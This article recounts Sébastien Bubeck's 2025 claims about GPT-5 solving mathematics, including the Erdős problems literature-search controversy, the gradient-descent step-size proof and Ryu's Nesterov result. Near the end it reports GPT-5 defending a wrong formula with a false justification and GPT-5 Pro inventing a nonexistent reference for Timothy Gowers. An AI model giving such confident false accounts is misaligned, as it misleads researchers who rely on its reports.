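# Sébastien Bubeck's 2025 claims about GPT-5 and mathematics, and the Erdős problems controversy

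## The people, the list of problems and the October 2025 posts

In August 2025 Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, announced that the company's model GPT-5 Pro had proved a better bound than the one in a recent paper on convex optimization, the mathematics of minimizing bowl-shaped functions. The proof was correct, but a revised version of the paper, already published, contained an even better bound. In October Bubeck and colleagues announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had located these solutions in published work, some of it decades old, but many readers took them for new proofs. Bubeck and his colleague Kevin Weil soon deleted their posts.

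### Bubeck, Weil and GPT-5

Bubeck, born in 1985, is a French-American computer scientist. He took his doctorate at Lille, taught at Princeton, and became vice president of applied research at Microsoft before joining OpenAI in 2024. He researches machine learning theory and optimization, and published a book on convex optimization in 2015, so in August he was testing the model in a field where he could check the answer himself. The Erdős problems are mostly in number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging), and two other mathematicians did the searching for those. One of them, Mark Sellke, had been writing papers with Bubeck since at least 2019.

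Many people outside his field knew Bubeck for a single paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023). In it, he and his co-authors worked through examples from mathematics, coding, medicine and law. They concluded that OpenAI's GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. The paper drew wide interest and much scorn. Gary Marcus still calls it "oversold" in *Erdosgate*, a newsletter post about the October episode. By 2025 a fair number of readers already had firm opinions about how Bubeck describes what models can do.

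OpenAI released GPT-5, a large language model, in August 2025. GPT-5 Pro is the version that reasons longest before it answers. Weil was then the vice president in charge of OpenAI for Science, the company's effort to use its models in research.

### Erdős's problems and Bloom's list

Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who for years at a time lived out of a suitcase and stayed with friends. He published more than 1,500 papers and scattered problems through them and his letters. He offered prize money for some of the problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, published in August 2026, the prizes ranged from a token $10 to thousands of dollars for problems he thought hard or important. The problems also vary widely in difficulty. Some are central to number theory and others are curiosities that perhaps a handful of people ever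 tried, so a reader can infer very little about how hard a problem is from the label "Erdős problem".

The answers are scattered as well. A solution to one of the obscure problems rarely merits its own journal submission and other mathematicians rarely cite it, as Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* explains, so it can be forgotten almost at once. As a graduate student, Mehtaab Sawhney, the Columbia University mathematician who ran the October search with Sellke, spent time on Problem 490 and recommended it to other students as a beautiful question. He eventually came across a 1976 paper, "On a problem of P. Erdős", that had solved it. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) tell the story in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, the collection of case studies that OpenAI researchers and outside scientists published that November.

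Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, also had trouble keeping track of Erdős's problems. In early 2023 he began a list for his own use, then put it on a website, erdosproblems.com, with code that ChatGPT had written for him. By August 2025 he had catalogued nearly 1,000 problems, and that month he added a comment function, which turned the site into a meeting place for professionals and amateurs. At the end of October the list had 1,105 problems, of which 685 were marked "open".

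The dispute centers on what that status means. Mathematicians ordinarily call a problem open if nobody has solved it, but on Bloom's site in October 2025, "open" meant that Bloom knew of no paper with a solution. Bloom concedes in the site's FAQ that the statuses are not up to date, and tells visitors, "Do not assume that an 'unsolved' problem is in fact unsolved." Sawhney and Sellke, in their part of the November collection, give the label slightly more weight, taking it to mean roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one.

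On either reading, regular users of the site had good reason to be wary of the word "open" before October. Quanta Magazine counted 111 problems that moved from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and some of those had been solved years earlier. Someone who had never visited the site wouldn't have known this and would have taken "open" in its usual sense.

### Three meanings of "found a solution"

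"Found a solution" is an everyday phrase among mathematicians, and it covers three different achievements.

A person or a model may prove something that nobody had proved before, which is what most people take the phrase to mean when the problem is famous. The finder may instead rediscover a known result, deriving it without having seen the existing proof. This adds nothing to mathematics, though it can be good evidence of what the finder is able to do. Or the finder may locate an existing publication that answers the question. Such a literature search involves no new proof, but it can save someone months of work on a problem that is already settled.

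OpenAI's own researchers made these distinctions a month after the controversy. Bubeck and colleagues put the August result in a chapter on "independent rediscovery of known results", the Erdős search in a chapter on "deep literature search", and new theorems in a separate chapter. If the October 17 posts had used those three headings, there would have been little to argue about.

A model that appears to derive a proof may have been trained on it. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a 2026 paper introducing a test built from problems on Bloom's list, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from reproducing a published solution to recombining known techniques in ways that amount to real research. They add that it can be difficult to place a given solution on this spectrum. The ten solutions of October 2025 were easy to place, because GPT-5 had returned references to papers and the people who received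 them knew what they were.

### From "solved 20 years ago" to "previously unsolved"

The search began on an idle evening that October, when Sawhney was browsing Bloom's site and came across Problem 339, a question about sums of whole numbers. It seemed too approachable to still be unsolved. In the past he would have searched Google for a reference, but lately he had been using ChatGPT instead, so he gave it the problem. "And then it just told me there was a reference," he recalled to Scientific American. He contacted Sellke, who had recently taken leave from his academic post to work for OpenAI.

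Bubeck dates his public post about Problem 339 to October 11. eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) dates it to October 12, probably because of a time zone difference. He called GPT-5 Pro "superhuman at literature search" and joked that it had solved the problem by realizing that somebody had already solved it 20 years earlier. The joke plays on two senses of "solved", but hardly anyone could have thought he meant that the model had written a proof, since he had specifically praised its literature search and mentioned the earlier solution.

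Six days later, on Friday, October 17, Sellke reported on a much larger search. He wrote that he and Sawhney had used thousands of GPT-5 queries to find solutions to ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open", and significant partial progress on eleven others. He gave the number of every problem but no dates for the solutions, and this time he did not mention literature search. A careful reader could still find signs that the results came from existing literature. The post was in the same thread as Bubeck's joke about Problem 339, which was among the ten, and "listed as open" described only the problems' status on a list. For Problem 827, one of the eleven, Sellke also credited two human mathematicians with explaining and repairing an error in Erdős's original paper, which would be odd if GPT-5 had made the discovery itself.

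Then Bubeck announced that the acceleration of science by AI had begun and that two researchers had found solutions to ten Erdős problems with help from GPT-5. This post also dropped the words "listed as open". "Found" can mean either locating a published solution or proving a new one, but next to such a large claim about science, most readers would take it to mean proving. According to Marcus, 100,000 people viewed the post.

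Weil resolved the ambiguity incorrectly. "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems," he wrote, adding that it had made progress on eleven others and that all of them had "been open for decades". Sellke had described the problems' entries in a database, but Weil claimed that the problems themselves had been unsolved, which was false. Problem 1043, for instance, comes from a 1958 paper, and its answer was in print by 1961. Weil also credited GPT-5 with finding the solutions, whereas Sellke had written that he and Sawhney found them using GPT-5, and Bubeck that two researchers found them with its help. Boris Power, also of OpenAI, echoed Weil's claim.

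Each writer shortened the previous writer's post and made it a little more enthusiastic. The individual changes were small, but three posts in one day turned an accurate report into an untrue one. Ten new proofs at once would have been an astonishing result in October 2025. The first Erdős solution that Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, described as "more or less" the autonomous work of an AI came in January 2026, and it was for one problem.

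### Bloom's correction and the deletions

Bloom replied the same day, introducing himself as the owner of the website and calling the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that GPT-5 had found references that solved the problems and that he personally had not known about. Nusca (2025) quotes him correctly in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, but The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, and other reports misquote the phrase as "a dramatic misinterpretation". The error shifts the blame from the person who made the claim, whom Bloom meant to fault, to its readers.

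In a second post, he wrote that GPT-5 had been a very useful tool for searching the literature and a valuable addition to the site. He said this ability was "already useful and impressive enough" without anyone describing it as something else.

OpenAI's competitors were less kind. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wrote "This is embarrassing." Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Meta, wrote "Hoisted by their own GPTards," a pun on "hoist with his own petard," which means blown up by one's own bomb. Both men were right on the facts, though rivalry with OpenAI may explain some of their relish.

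Weil deleted his post. Bubeck deleted his the next day and apologized, writing that he had not meant to mislead anyone and had thought his phrasing was clear, given what he had posted the week before. A few days later he published a long explanation, parts of which Marcus quotes. He conceded that his posts had created "a lot of unnecessary confusion". He wrote that he had been excited about how tools like GPT-5 can help researchers find and connect what is already known, which had previously been impossible or far more time-consuming, and never about AI discovering new results on its own. He ended by addressing his joke about Problem 339, which he had "obviously meant as tongue-in-cheek", and acknowledged that the moment called for "a more serious tone".

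### Did Bubeck mean to mislead?

Marcus did not believe Bubeck's explanation. "I don't know anybody who believes his retrenchment," he wrote, and he repeated a friend's comparison with a man who tells his girlfriend he has "figured out" a problem when he has only googled it. He saw the episode as part of a pattern. In 2019 OpenAI had claimed that its robot hand "solved" the Rubik's cube, which Marcus also thought misleading, and the company had refused to correct the claim. He was almost as critical of the people who had believed Bubeck, because he thought they should have looked for evidence of such an extraordinary claim.

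The Decoder argued that Bubeck knew exactly what GPT-5 had contributed and chose the ambiguous phrase anyway. This point is narrower than the other and, I think, more damaging.

The October 11 post is evidence against that. If Bubeck had been planning to pass off citations as proofs, he probably wouldn't have told the same followers six days earlier that the first one was a citation. People who know the background to a sentence are also poor judges of how it will read to those who don't. But people see posts on X without the earlier ones, and Bubeck had used the platform long enough to know that. His later explanation is also incomplete, because he ended it by regretting a joke in the clear October 11 post, when it was the unclear October 17 post that caused the trouble. The evidence supports carelessness better than deceit, but the October 17 post misled readers in either case.

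In January 2026 The Decoder described the claim that a GPT model had "found" a solution as technically true. Bubeck can use that defense, but it doesn't cover Weil's phrase "previously unsolved". The simplest explanation is that Weil misread "listed as open", as any outsider might have. However, he was the executive responsible for the company's scientific work, and he could have asked his colleague Sellke.

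### What the critics concluded about GPT-5

Much of the coverage that followed was too critical. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took the affair as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier", and wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own. The claim that it presented them as its own is wrong, because Weil, not GPT-5, had credited the model with the solutions. GPT-5 had supplied references to other people's papers, which is how Sawhney and Sellke were able to check them.

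MIT Technology Review and Bloom both thought the hype had hidden a useful result. The model had found papers that Bloom, who keeps the list, had missed. Tao likewise thought the most immediate use of AI in mathematics was in tedious tasks, notably literature search, more than in attempts on the hardest open problems.

Other critics were wrong to infer from the episode that such models cannot reason. Sawhney and Sellke's prompts had asked GPT-5 to search the internet for a solution or partial progress, so the fact that it found a paper doesn't show whether it could have proved the theorem. The August experiment is more relevant to that question because Bubeck had asked for a proof.

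## The August 2025 claim: a better step-size bound for gradient descent

On August 20, 2025, two months before the Erdős posts, Bubeck wrote on X that GPT-5 Pro could prove "new interesting mathematics". His evidence was a theorem about gradient descent, a basic method for finding the lowest point of a function. The proof takes less than a page, so readers can follow exactly what the model did.

### Gradient descent and the step-size question

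The gradient of a function f at a point x, written ∇f(x), points in the direction in which f rises fastest, and its length is the steepness there. Gradient descent repeatedly moves in the opposite direction:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − η∇f(xₙ)

The step size η stays the same throughout. The theory is simplest for functions that are convex and L-smooth. A function is convex if a straight line between two points of its graph never passes below the graph, so it is shaped like a bowl with no false valleys. It is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, which limits how sharply the graph can bend. On such a function, gradient descent approaches the minimum for any step size below 2/L.

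In March 2025 Guy Barzilai of Tel Aviv University and Ohad Shamir of the Weizmann Institute posted a paper on a different question, whether the optimization curve is convex. This curve plots the function value after each step against the step number, with the points joined. For these step sizes it always goes down, and if it is convex, each drop is no larger than the last. If it isn't, the values can level off and then fall sharply, so someone watching them can't easily tell when to stop. Barzilai and Shamir knew of no earlier work on the problem.

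Barzilai and Shamir first proved that the curve is convex for every step size up to 1/L. They also gave a counterexample for step sizes between 1.75/L and 2/L, and left the range in between open. Moslem Zamani of UCLouvain joined them for version 2, which closed the gap by proving that the curve is convex up to 1.75/L. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the three-author paper, *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?*, in June 2025, two months before Bubeck's experiment.

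### Why the limit is 1.75

The counterexample needs only one variable. With L = 1, the function f(x) is x²/2 for x up to 1 and x − 1/2 beyond, so its graph is a parabola that continues as a straight line of slope 1. The minimum is at 0. The first two steps from −1.8 are as follows.

| Step size | After one step | After two steps | First drop | Second drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.9 | −0.45 | 1.215 | 0.304 |
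| 1.75 | 1.35 | −0.4 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 1.8 | 1.44 | −0.36 | 0.68 | 0.875 |

At step size 1.8, the first step overshoots the minimum and lands well up the other side, so the value falls by only 0.68. The point is now on the straight part, where the slope is gentler than the parabola's would be, and the next step brings it back close to the bottom. The second drop is therefore larger than the first, so the curve is not convex. For step sizes η from about 1.56 to 2, the first drop minus the second is 0.32(η − 1.75)(η − 14), which is negative when η is above 1.75.

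The straight part is essential because, as Le (2025) notes in *Convexity of Optimization Curves*, the curve stays convex for purely quadratic functions at step sizes up to 2/L. On the parabola x²/2, for example, each step multiplies the function value by (1 − η)², so the drops shrink by the same factor.

### What GPT-5 Pro proved

Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro version 1 of the paper and asked it to improve the step-size condition in the paper's main theorem without adding any hypotheses. After 17 minutes and 35 seconds, it returned a proof that the curve is convex up to 1.5/L, which covers two thirds of the range that version 1 had left open. Bubeck checked the proof and found it correct. According to Bubeck and colleagues, he had not tried the experiment on any other paper, so this wasn't the best of many attempts.

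The proof compares three consecutive points, x₀, x₁ and x₂, with gradients g₀, g₁ and g₂. The first drop in f is D₀ = f(x₀) − f(x₁), and the second is D₁ = f(x₁) − f(x₂). A dot denotes the inner product of two vectors, and |v|² is the squared length of v. The goal is to show that D₀ − D₁ is never negative.

A convex function lies on or above each of its tangents. If it is also L-smooth, a known inequality, found in Yurii Nesterov's textbook on convex optimization, adds a minimum gap: the squared difference between the two gradients, divided by 2L. For the point x₀ and the tangent at x₁, this gives

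D₀ ≥ η g₁·g₀ + |g₁ − g₀|²/(2L)

For the second drop the model used only the ordinary tangent property at x₁:

D₁ ≤ η|g₁|²

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

D₀ − D₁ ≥ −η g₁·(g₁ − g₀) + |g₁ − g₀|²/(2L)

Next the model replaced the leading g₁ with g₀ + (g₁ − g₀):

D₀ − D₁ ≥ −η g₀·(g₁ − g₀) + (1/(2L) − η)|g₁ − g₀|²

Only the term −η g₀·(g₁ − g₀) is still awkward. Since x₁ − x₀ = −ηg₀, it equals (x₁ − x₀)·(g₁ − g₀), and for convex L-smooth functions this product is always at least |g₁ − g₀|²/L, a standard property called cocoercivity. Hence

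D₀ − D₁ ≥ (3/(2L) − η)|g₁ − g₀|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the right-hand side is at least zero whenever η ≤ 3/(2L), which is the model's bound.

### The human proof

The proof in version 2 uses the sharpened tangent inequality three times: for x₀ and the tangent at x₁, for x₂ and the tangent at x₀, and for x₂ and the tangent at x₁. It multiplies these by 3/2, 1/2 and 1/2 and adds them up. The function values combine into D₀ − D₁, and the rest simplifies to

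D₀ − D₁ ≥ (3/(4L) − η/2)|g₁ − g₀|² + (|g₂ − g₀|² + |g₂ − g₁|²)/(4L)

The sum in the last bracket is smallest when g₂ lies midway between g₀ and g₁, where it equals half of |g₁ − g₀|². That leaves ½(7/(4L) − η)|g₁ − g₀|², which is at least zero when η ≤ 1.75/L. In the worked example at step size 1.75, the three gradients are −1.8, 1 and −0.4. The last is midway between the other two, so the bound is exact there and the two drops are equal.

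Bubeck and colleagues describe GPT-5's argument as a more canonical variant of the version 1 proof, and say that the version 2 proof needs a clever weighting. GPT-5's argument and the version 2 proof are more similar than that suggests, since one can also write GPT-5's argument as a weighted sum of tangent inequalities, with weights 2, 1 and 1. The important difference is that GPT-5 compared only neighboring points, and no choice of weights on those comparisons extends the bound past 1.5/L. The version 2 proof covers the rest of the range by comparing x₂ directly with x₀, a step GPT-5 did not find.

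### Was it new?

The 1.5/L bound was better than anything in version 1. But version 2 was already public, and its stronger theorem covered every step size that the 1.5/L bound covers, so the new bound added nothing to what mathematicians knew about the question. Bubeck pointed out version 2's stronger result in his thread, but not in the opening post, which is the part most people saw.

Even some mathematicians left out the qualification. In *Mathematical research with GPT-5*, written at the University of Luxembourg within weeks of the thread, Diez, da Maia and Nourdin (2025) describe the post as reporting that GPT-5 Pro had solved an open problem. Their summary doesn't mention version 2. They recall that many non-specialists saw the post as a historic moment, while researchers in the field were more reserved.

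Bubeck had good reasons to think that the model hadn't copied version 2. The model's bound of 1.5/L was weaker, and a model copying version 2 would probably have given the better one. Its proof also lacks the comparison that the version 2 proof depends on. Bubeck inspected the model's reasoning traces and saw no web search, but the published account includes only the prompt and the proof, so readers can't check the traces. The model's knowledge cutoff also supports his view. OpenAI's developer page for the model, *GPT-5 pro*, lists it as September 30, 2024, more than five months before version 1 appeared.

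Copying is therefore very unlikely, but the model still had a lot of help. Version 1 supplied the question, a proof to build on and a counterexample that ruled out anything above 1.75/L. The prompt also implied that the bound could be improved.

Ernest Ryu, a UCLA mathematician who specializes in convex optimization, judged that an experienced PhD student could have worked out the proof in a few hours. According to Diez and colleagues, his reason was that it relies mainly on Nesterov's inequality, which specialists already know. Bubeck and colleagues later gave a similar estimate, that some experts would have needed hours and most a few days. Getting that much work from one short prompt was useful, and in August 2025 it was impressive, but "new interesting mathematics" suggests considerably more.

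Specialists can also get numerical help with such proofs from performance estimation, in which a computer calculates an algorithm's worst performance on a given class of functions. The calculation yields weights for combining the inequalities. Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta have since combined this method with language models in *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026). Their system finds a good algorithm numerically, has a model work out the formulas and a proof, and checks the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. People then interpret the result and write it up.

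Bubeck's post prompted Diez and colleagues to run their own experiment. They gave GPT-5 a recent probability theorem, which shows that certain sums of random quantities approach the normal distribution (the bell curve), and asked how fast they do so. They say the problem wasn't especially hard, and that they knew of no published answer because nobody had looked into it. Bubeck had got a clean result on the first try, but here GPT-5 used the right tools and stated a broadly correct result with one wrong formula that could have invalidated the whole proof. When they asked it to check the formula, it gave a wrong justification for it. It corrected the mistake only after they pointed to the equation they doubted and asked why it should hold.

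### From new mathematics to rediscovery

By November OpenAI was describing the August result more modestly. In the chapter on rediscovery, Bubeck writes that the goal was "merely to see if GPT-5 could reproduce the main result" of the paper. He says he chose this paper because it had a weaker first version and a stronger second one, and a model that could get from the first to the second by itself could in principle have sped up the authors' work. He concludes that GPT-5 got about halfway.

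Bubeck's choice to upload an older version of the paper suggests that the November label isn't entirely a rewriting of history, since someone who simply wanted to work on the problem would have uploaded the latest version. But in August he had led with the claim of new mathematics, and the November label is more accurate.

Bubeck and colleagues also report that internal OpenAI models, which can think for a few hours, derived the optimal bound of 1.75/L from the question alone, without being given version 1. That would be a full rediscovery. But they print no proof and don't say when the models' training data ended. The 1.75/L theorem had been in print for five months by then, so this claim lacks the safeguards against copying that make the August result convincing.

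### Ryu's result on Nesterov's method

That October, Ryu obtained a result that fits Bubeck's original description much better. It concerns a faster version of gradient descent that Nesterov introduced in 1983. Nesterov's method adds momentum, so each step also continues partway in the direction of the previous one. After k steps, the guaranteed gap between the function value and the minimum is of order 1/k², compared with 1/k for plain gradient descent. A bowl with a flat bottom has many lowest points, and nobody had proved that the method always settles on one of them rather than moving among them forever. Jang and Ryu (2025) proved in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* that it always does.

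Ryu and several other researchers had tried the problem before and failed. This time he worked with GPT-5 Pro for about twelve hours over three days, according to OpenAI's *How GPT-5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025). About 80% of the model's arguments were wrong. Ryu discarded those, picked out the promising ideas and prompted the model to develop them. He told OpenAI that, working alone, he would have given up after three days.

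The work began with a simplified version in which the point X(t) glides continuously instead of jumping. For every lowest point z, mathematicians already knew an "energy" that never increases along the path:

t²(f(X) − f*) + ½|tX′ + 2(X − z)|²

Here f* is the minimum value and X′ is the velocity. Suppose that the path keeps coming back to two lowest points, z₁ and z₂. The new idea was to subtract the energy for z₂ from the energy for z₁. The terms with the function value and the squared speed cancel, which leaves a simple equation for the squared distance to z₁ minus the squared distance to z₂. It follows from this equation that the difference approaches a single limit. The difference is close to −|z₁ − z₂|² near z₁ and close to +|z₁ − z₂|² near z₂. Since the limit must equal both values, z₁ and z₂ are the same point.

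Ryu announced the continuous result on October 21 and the one for Nesterov's actual method on October 24. Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen (2025) built on his first post, proved the second result independently in *The Iterates of Nesterov's Accelerated Algorithm Converge in The Critical Regimes*, and sent him their manuscript that same day. So the theorem was new when Ryu announced it, and other experts thought it worth extending at once. Jang and Ryu call the proof simple in hindsight and say that people could have found it without AI, but nobody who tried had done so.

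Jang and Ryu also report that GPT-5 Pro produced a complete and correct proof of the continuous case from a single prompt, on the third try and with a hint to consider pairs of possible limit points. However, the transcript they print has a gap. The model subtracts from the energy an integral that might grow without limit, treats the result as bounded below, and concludes that the integral of t|X′|² is finite. Jang and Ryu write that existing techniques fail to establish this estimate here, and they suspect it may be false. The transcript also contains the key subtraction, which works with the ordinary energy used in their own proof.

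An early version of their paper claimed partial results for the continuous equation with less friction. The model had generated the argument, and they had not checked it carefully enough. They later found an error that invalidated it and withdrew the claim.

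## How GPT-5 found published solutions to problems listed as open

In October, after their success with Problem 339, Sawhney and Sellke asked GPT-5 whether anyone had already published an answer to each problem that Bloom's site listed as open. This differed from Bubeck's request in August, when he asked GPT-5 Pro to improve a theorem. Sawhney and Sellke describe the search in the November collection by Bubeck and colleagues.

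### The procedure and the tally

For each problem, GPT-5 received a link to the problem's page or a screenshot of it, and an instruction to search the internet for a solution even though the site listed the problem as open. Without that last part, the model might have just repeated that the problem was open. If GPT-5 found no solution, it was to report any partial progress worth mentioning on the site. The wording was the same for every problem and contained no mathematical hints. The problem numbers didn't help the search either, because they date only from early 2024 and don't appear in older papers.

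Sawhney and Sellke ran some of the queries in the ordinary ChatGPT window. For the rest, they used OpenAI's programming interface and internal tools, which let them send many queries at once and have GPT-5 filter the answers. They then checked the references themselves. Sellke mentioned thousands of queries in his post, an average of several per problem. The automation saved labor, but they expect that anyone using ChatGPT could have got similar results on a single problem.

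| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Published solution (10) | 223, 339, 494, 515, 621, 822, 883 (second part), 903, 1043, 1079 |
| Noteworthy partial progress (10) | 32, 167, 188, 750, 788, 811, 827, 829, 1011, 1017 |
| Misprint corrected (1) | 1041 |

In the post, Sellke had generously counted Problem 1041 as an eleventh case of progress, though GPT-5 had only helped to correct the problem's wording. The problem concerns a polynomial f whose roots all lie less than 1 from the origin. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 1041*, an entry in a collection of conjectures written in Lean, states the question as of January 2026: must some path shorter than 2 connect two of the roots without leaving the region where |f(z)| is below 1? A straight line between two roots is always shorter than 2, but it may leave the region. An unsigned manuscript, *A Short Path Joining Two Zeros Inside a Polynomial Lemniscate*,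 offers a proof that such a path exists.

At the end of October, 685 problems were still listed as open. The ten solved problems had presumably lost that label by then, so the search had covered about 695. It found complete solutions to about one in 70 of them, and at least partial progress on about one in 35.

The share of "open" problems that already had a published solution was surely higher than the October search showed. By February 2026, according to Scientific American, AI tools had helped to get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved since October, mostly through literature search. Newer models and newly listed problems may account for some of those, but the October search probably missed more solutions than it found.

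In January, Tao (2026) put the true success rate of AI tools in attempts to make progress on open Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two". This measures something different from the 1.4% figure, so the similarity is a coincidence. He also warned that people rarely report their failures, which makes the tools look better than they are. Sawhney and Sellke's search is less affected by this because they tried the whole list and published the totals.

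### Problem 339: a paper with an obvious title

Mathematicians looking for a known result usually follow citations or guess search phrases. Sawhney and Sellke chose four cases to illustrate how both methods fail. They say little about the other seven solutions, some of which may have been easier to find.

A set of whole numbers is a basis of order r if every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of at most r members of the set, with repeats allowed. The square numbers, for instance, are a basis of order 4. Problem 339 is whether, for every basis of order r, the numbers that are sums of exactly r different members make up a share of the whole numbers that doesn't shrink to zero.

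Erdős and Ronald Graham posed this question in a 100-page problem collection from 1980, which roughly 700 later works cite. Searching them all for an answer would have taken a very long time. Visitors to the site's forum had discussed the problem without finding a solution. GPT-5 Pro found one from a screenshot on the first query.

*A proof of two Erdos' conjectures on restricted addition and further results* (Hegyvári, Hennecart and Plagne, 2003) proves that the answer is yes, and its abstract states the problem almost word for word. "Restricted addition" is the specialists' term for adding numbers that must all be different, and someone who knew it could probably have found the paper with an ordinary search. Following citations would have been less likely to work, since the database Scopus lists only eight papers that cite it. GPT-5 Pro was useful here mainly because it could find the paper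 for someone who didn't know the term.

### Problem 515: the same mathematics in other words

The solution to Problem 515 is harder to find by searching, because the paper that settles the problem never mentions Erdős or his question. The problem concerns entire functions, which are differentiable everywhere in the complex plane. Erdős asked whether, for every entire function f that is not a polynomial, there is a path to infinity along which the integral of 1/|f|^λ is finite for every positive λ. For f(z) = e^z, the positive real axis is such a path, since the integral of e^(−λx) from 0 to infinity is 1/λ.

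A 1984 paper had proved a more general theorem about integrals of e^(−F), where F is subharmonic, meaning that its value at any point is at most its average over any circle centered there. (Bubeck and colleagues print this inequality reversed.) If f is entire, then F = λ log|f| is subharmonic and e^(−F) equals 1/|f|^λ, so the theorem covers Erdős's integral. A search for the integral as Erdős wrote it would be unlikely to turn up a paper on subharmonic functions.

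Wherever f is zero, log|f| is minus infinity, which some definitions of "subharmonic" might exclude. GPT-5 directed Sawhney and Sellke to the passages showing that the 1984 definition allows this value.

Later GPT-5 also found a 256-page survey from 2018 that, on page 27, connects the theorem to Erdős's problem, where few people would look for it. GPT-5 may therefore have seen the connection in its training data, so the case is weaker evidence that the model can recognize the same mathematics in different vocabulary on its own.

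Nikita Zhivotovskiy of the University of California, Berkeley, ran a cleaner test of that ability in August 2025, which he describes in the same collection. He gave GPT-5 a theorem that he and his co-authors had proved for a problem in statistics but not yet made public. It says that any closed, bounded convex set in d dimensions with no negative coordinates can be "covered" by at most 2^(8d) of its points, meaning that every point of the set has coordinates at most 32 times those of one of the chosen points. GPT-5 pointed to a 2000 paper by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis on optimization with several competing goals, which uses the same kind of covering under the name "approximate Pareto set". The reference was relevant and led Zhivotovskiy and his colleagues to extend their theorem, though he writes that it could at first sight be mistaken for a made-up one.

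### Problem 1043: one sentence and a German paper

In 1958 Erdős and two co-authors published a list of 16 problems about polynomials, one of which is now Problem 1043. The problem is to determine whether, for every polynomial f with leading coefficient 1, the region of the plane where |f(z)| is at most 1 has a projection of length at most 2 onto some line.

For f(z) = z the region is a disc of radius 1, and its shadow has length 2 on every line. For f(z) = z² − 1 it is a figure eight about 2.83 wide, and its shadow on a vertical line has length 1. Both examples agree with the guess.

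Christian Pommerenke showed in 1961 that the guess is wrong. He used a star with five straight arms, each of length 4^(1/5), or about 1.32. This length gives the star the same "capacity", a measure of size used in complex analysis, as the regions in the problem. The star casts the same shadows as a regular pentagon with corners at its tips, so its shortest shadow has length 1.32 × (1 + cos 36°), or about 2.39. Using a theorem that let him approximate the star by the region of an actual polynomial, Pommerenke obtained a region whose every shadow is longer than 2.386. He also proved that every region in the problem has a shadow shorter than 3.30 on some line.

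The counterexample was easy to miss. It is a single sentence between two numbered theorems, and it refers to Erdős's question only as "Problem 10a" of another paper. For the star, the sentence cites page 73 of an earlier paper by Pommerenke, which is in German and contains most of the proof. The review of the 1961 paper in MathSciNet, the standard database of mathematical reviews, does not mention the result. GPT-5 found the sentence, then translated and explained the German proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could verify them.

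A month before the October search, a mathematician named Huang proved another theorem from the same 1961 paper. Huang's *Many Lemniscates with large diameter* (2025) shows that such a region can have any number of separate pieces, each with a diameter as close to 4 as one likes. According to Prime Reboot, a website that reproduces entries from Bloom's list, Huang did not know that Pommerenke had already proved this.

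### Problem 750: a missing step

GPT-5 found only a partial result for Problem 750, and it had to add a step of its own. The problem is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A graph has infinite chromatic number if no finite number of colors is enough to color its points so that joined points always have different colors. An independent set is a group of points with no lines between them.

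The partial question is whether, for a fixed small ε > 0, there is a graph of infinite chromatic number in which any m points include an independent set of at least (½ − ε)m. No finite number of colors would be enough for the whole graph, yet every finite piece would have an independent set containing nearly half its points, close to the minimum for a graph that can be colored with two colors.

A 1982 paper proves a slightly different result, that there are graphs of infinite chromatic number in which any m points include a bipartite subgraph with at least (1 − ε)m points. In a bipartite graph, the points split into two groups and every line runs from one group to the other. In GPT-5's argument, each group is therefore an independent set, and the larger one is big enough. With m = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the bipartite subgraph has at least 900 points, so its larger group has at least 450, more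 than the 400 the question requires.

Sawhney and Sellke call this deduction easy, but GPT-5 made it during the search without being asked, which a search engine that matches words could not have done. They write that finding the papers for Problems 515, 750 and 1043 took "a genuine understanding of mathematics". Problem 750 is the best evidence for that, because the literature they cite for it does not state the answer, which takes one more step to deduce.

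### How far the references could be trusted

Although language models have a reputation for inventing references, Sawhney and Sellke saw no case in which GPT-5 falsely reported finding a correct one. They found its references generally accurate and easy to check, though it sometimes exaggerated the importance of partial progress. However, they had also used GPT-5 to filter the answers, which may have removed some bad references before they saw them. They don't report how many leads they rejected, so readers can't tell from the tally how often GPT-5 was wrong.

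Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at the Collège de France and Cambridge, describes elsewhere in the collection how GPT-5 Pro gave him an invented reference. He had asked it whether a certain set of functions was compact, a property he needed to show that a sequence converged. It gave a proof that the set was compact, but one step relied on an unfamiliar version of a known theorem. When he asked for details, it cited a paper that did not exist, attributed to an author who had written on closely related topics. After he complained that he couldn't find the paper, the model cited a real one but named the wrong authors. As far as he could tell, that paper contained exactly the result he wanted.

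Gowers still judges GPT-5 favorably overall. He finds it significantly better than GPT-4 at locating results he suspects are already known. He says it rarely invents references and that even the invented ones can lead to something useful.

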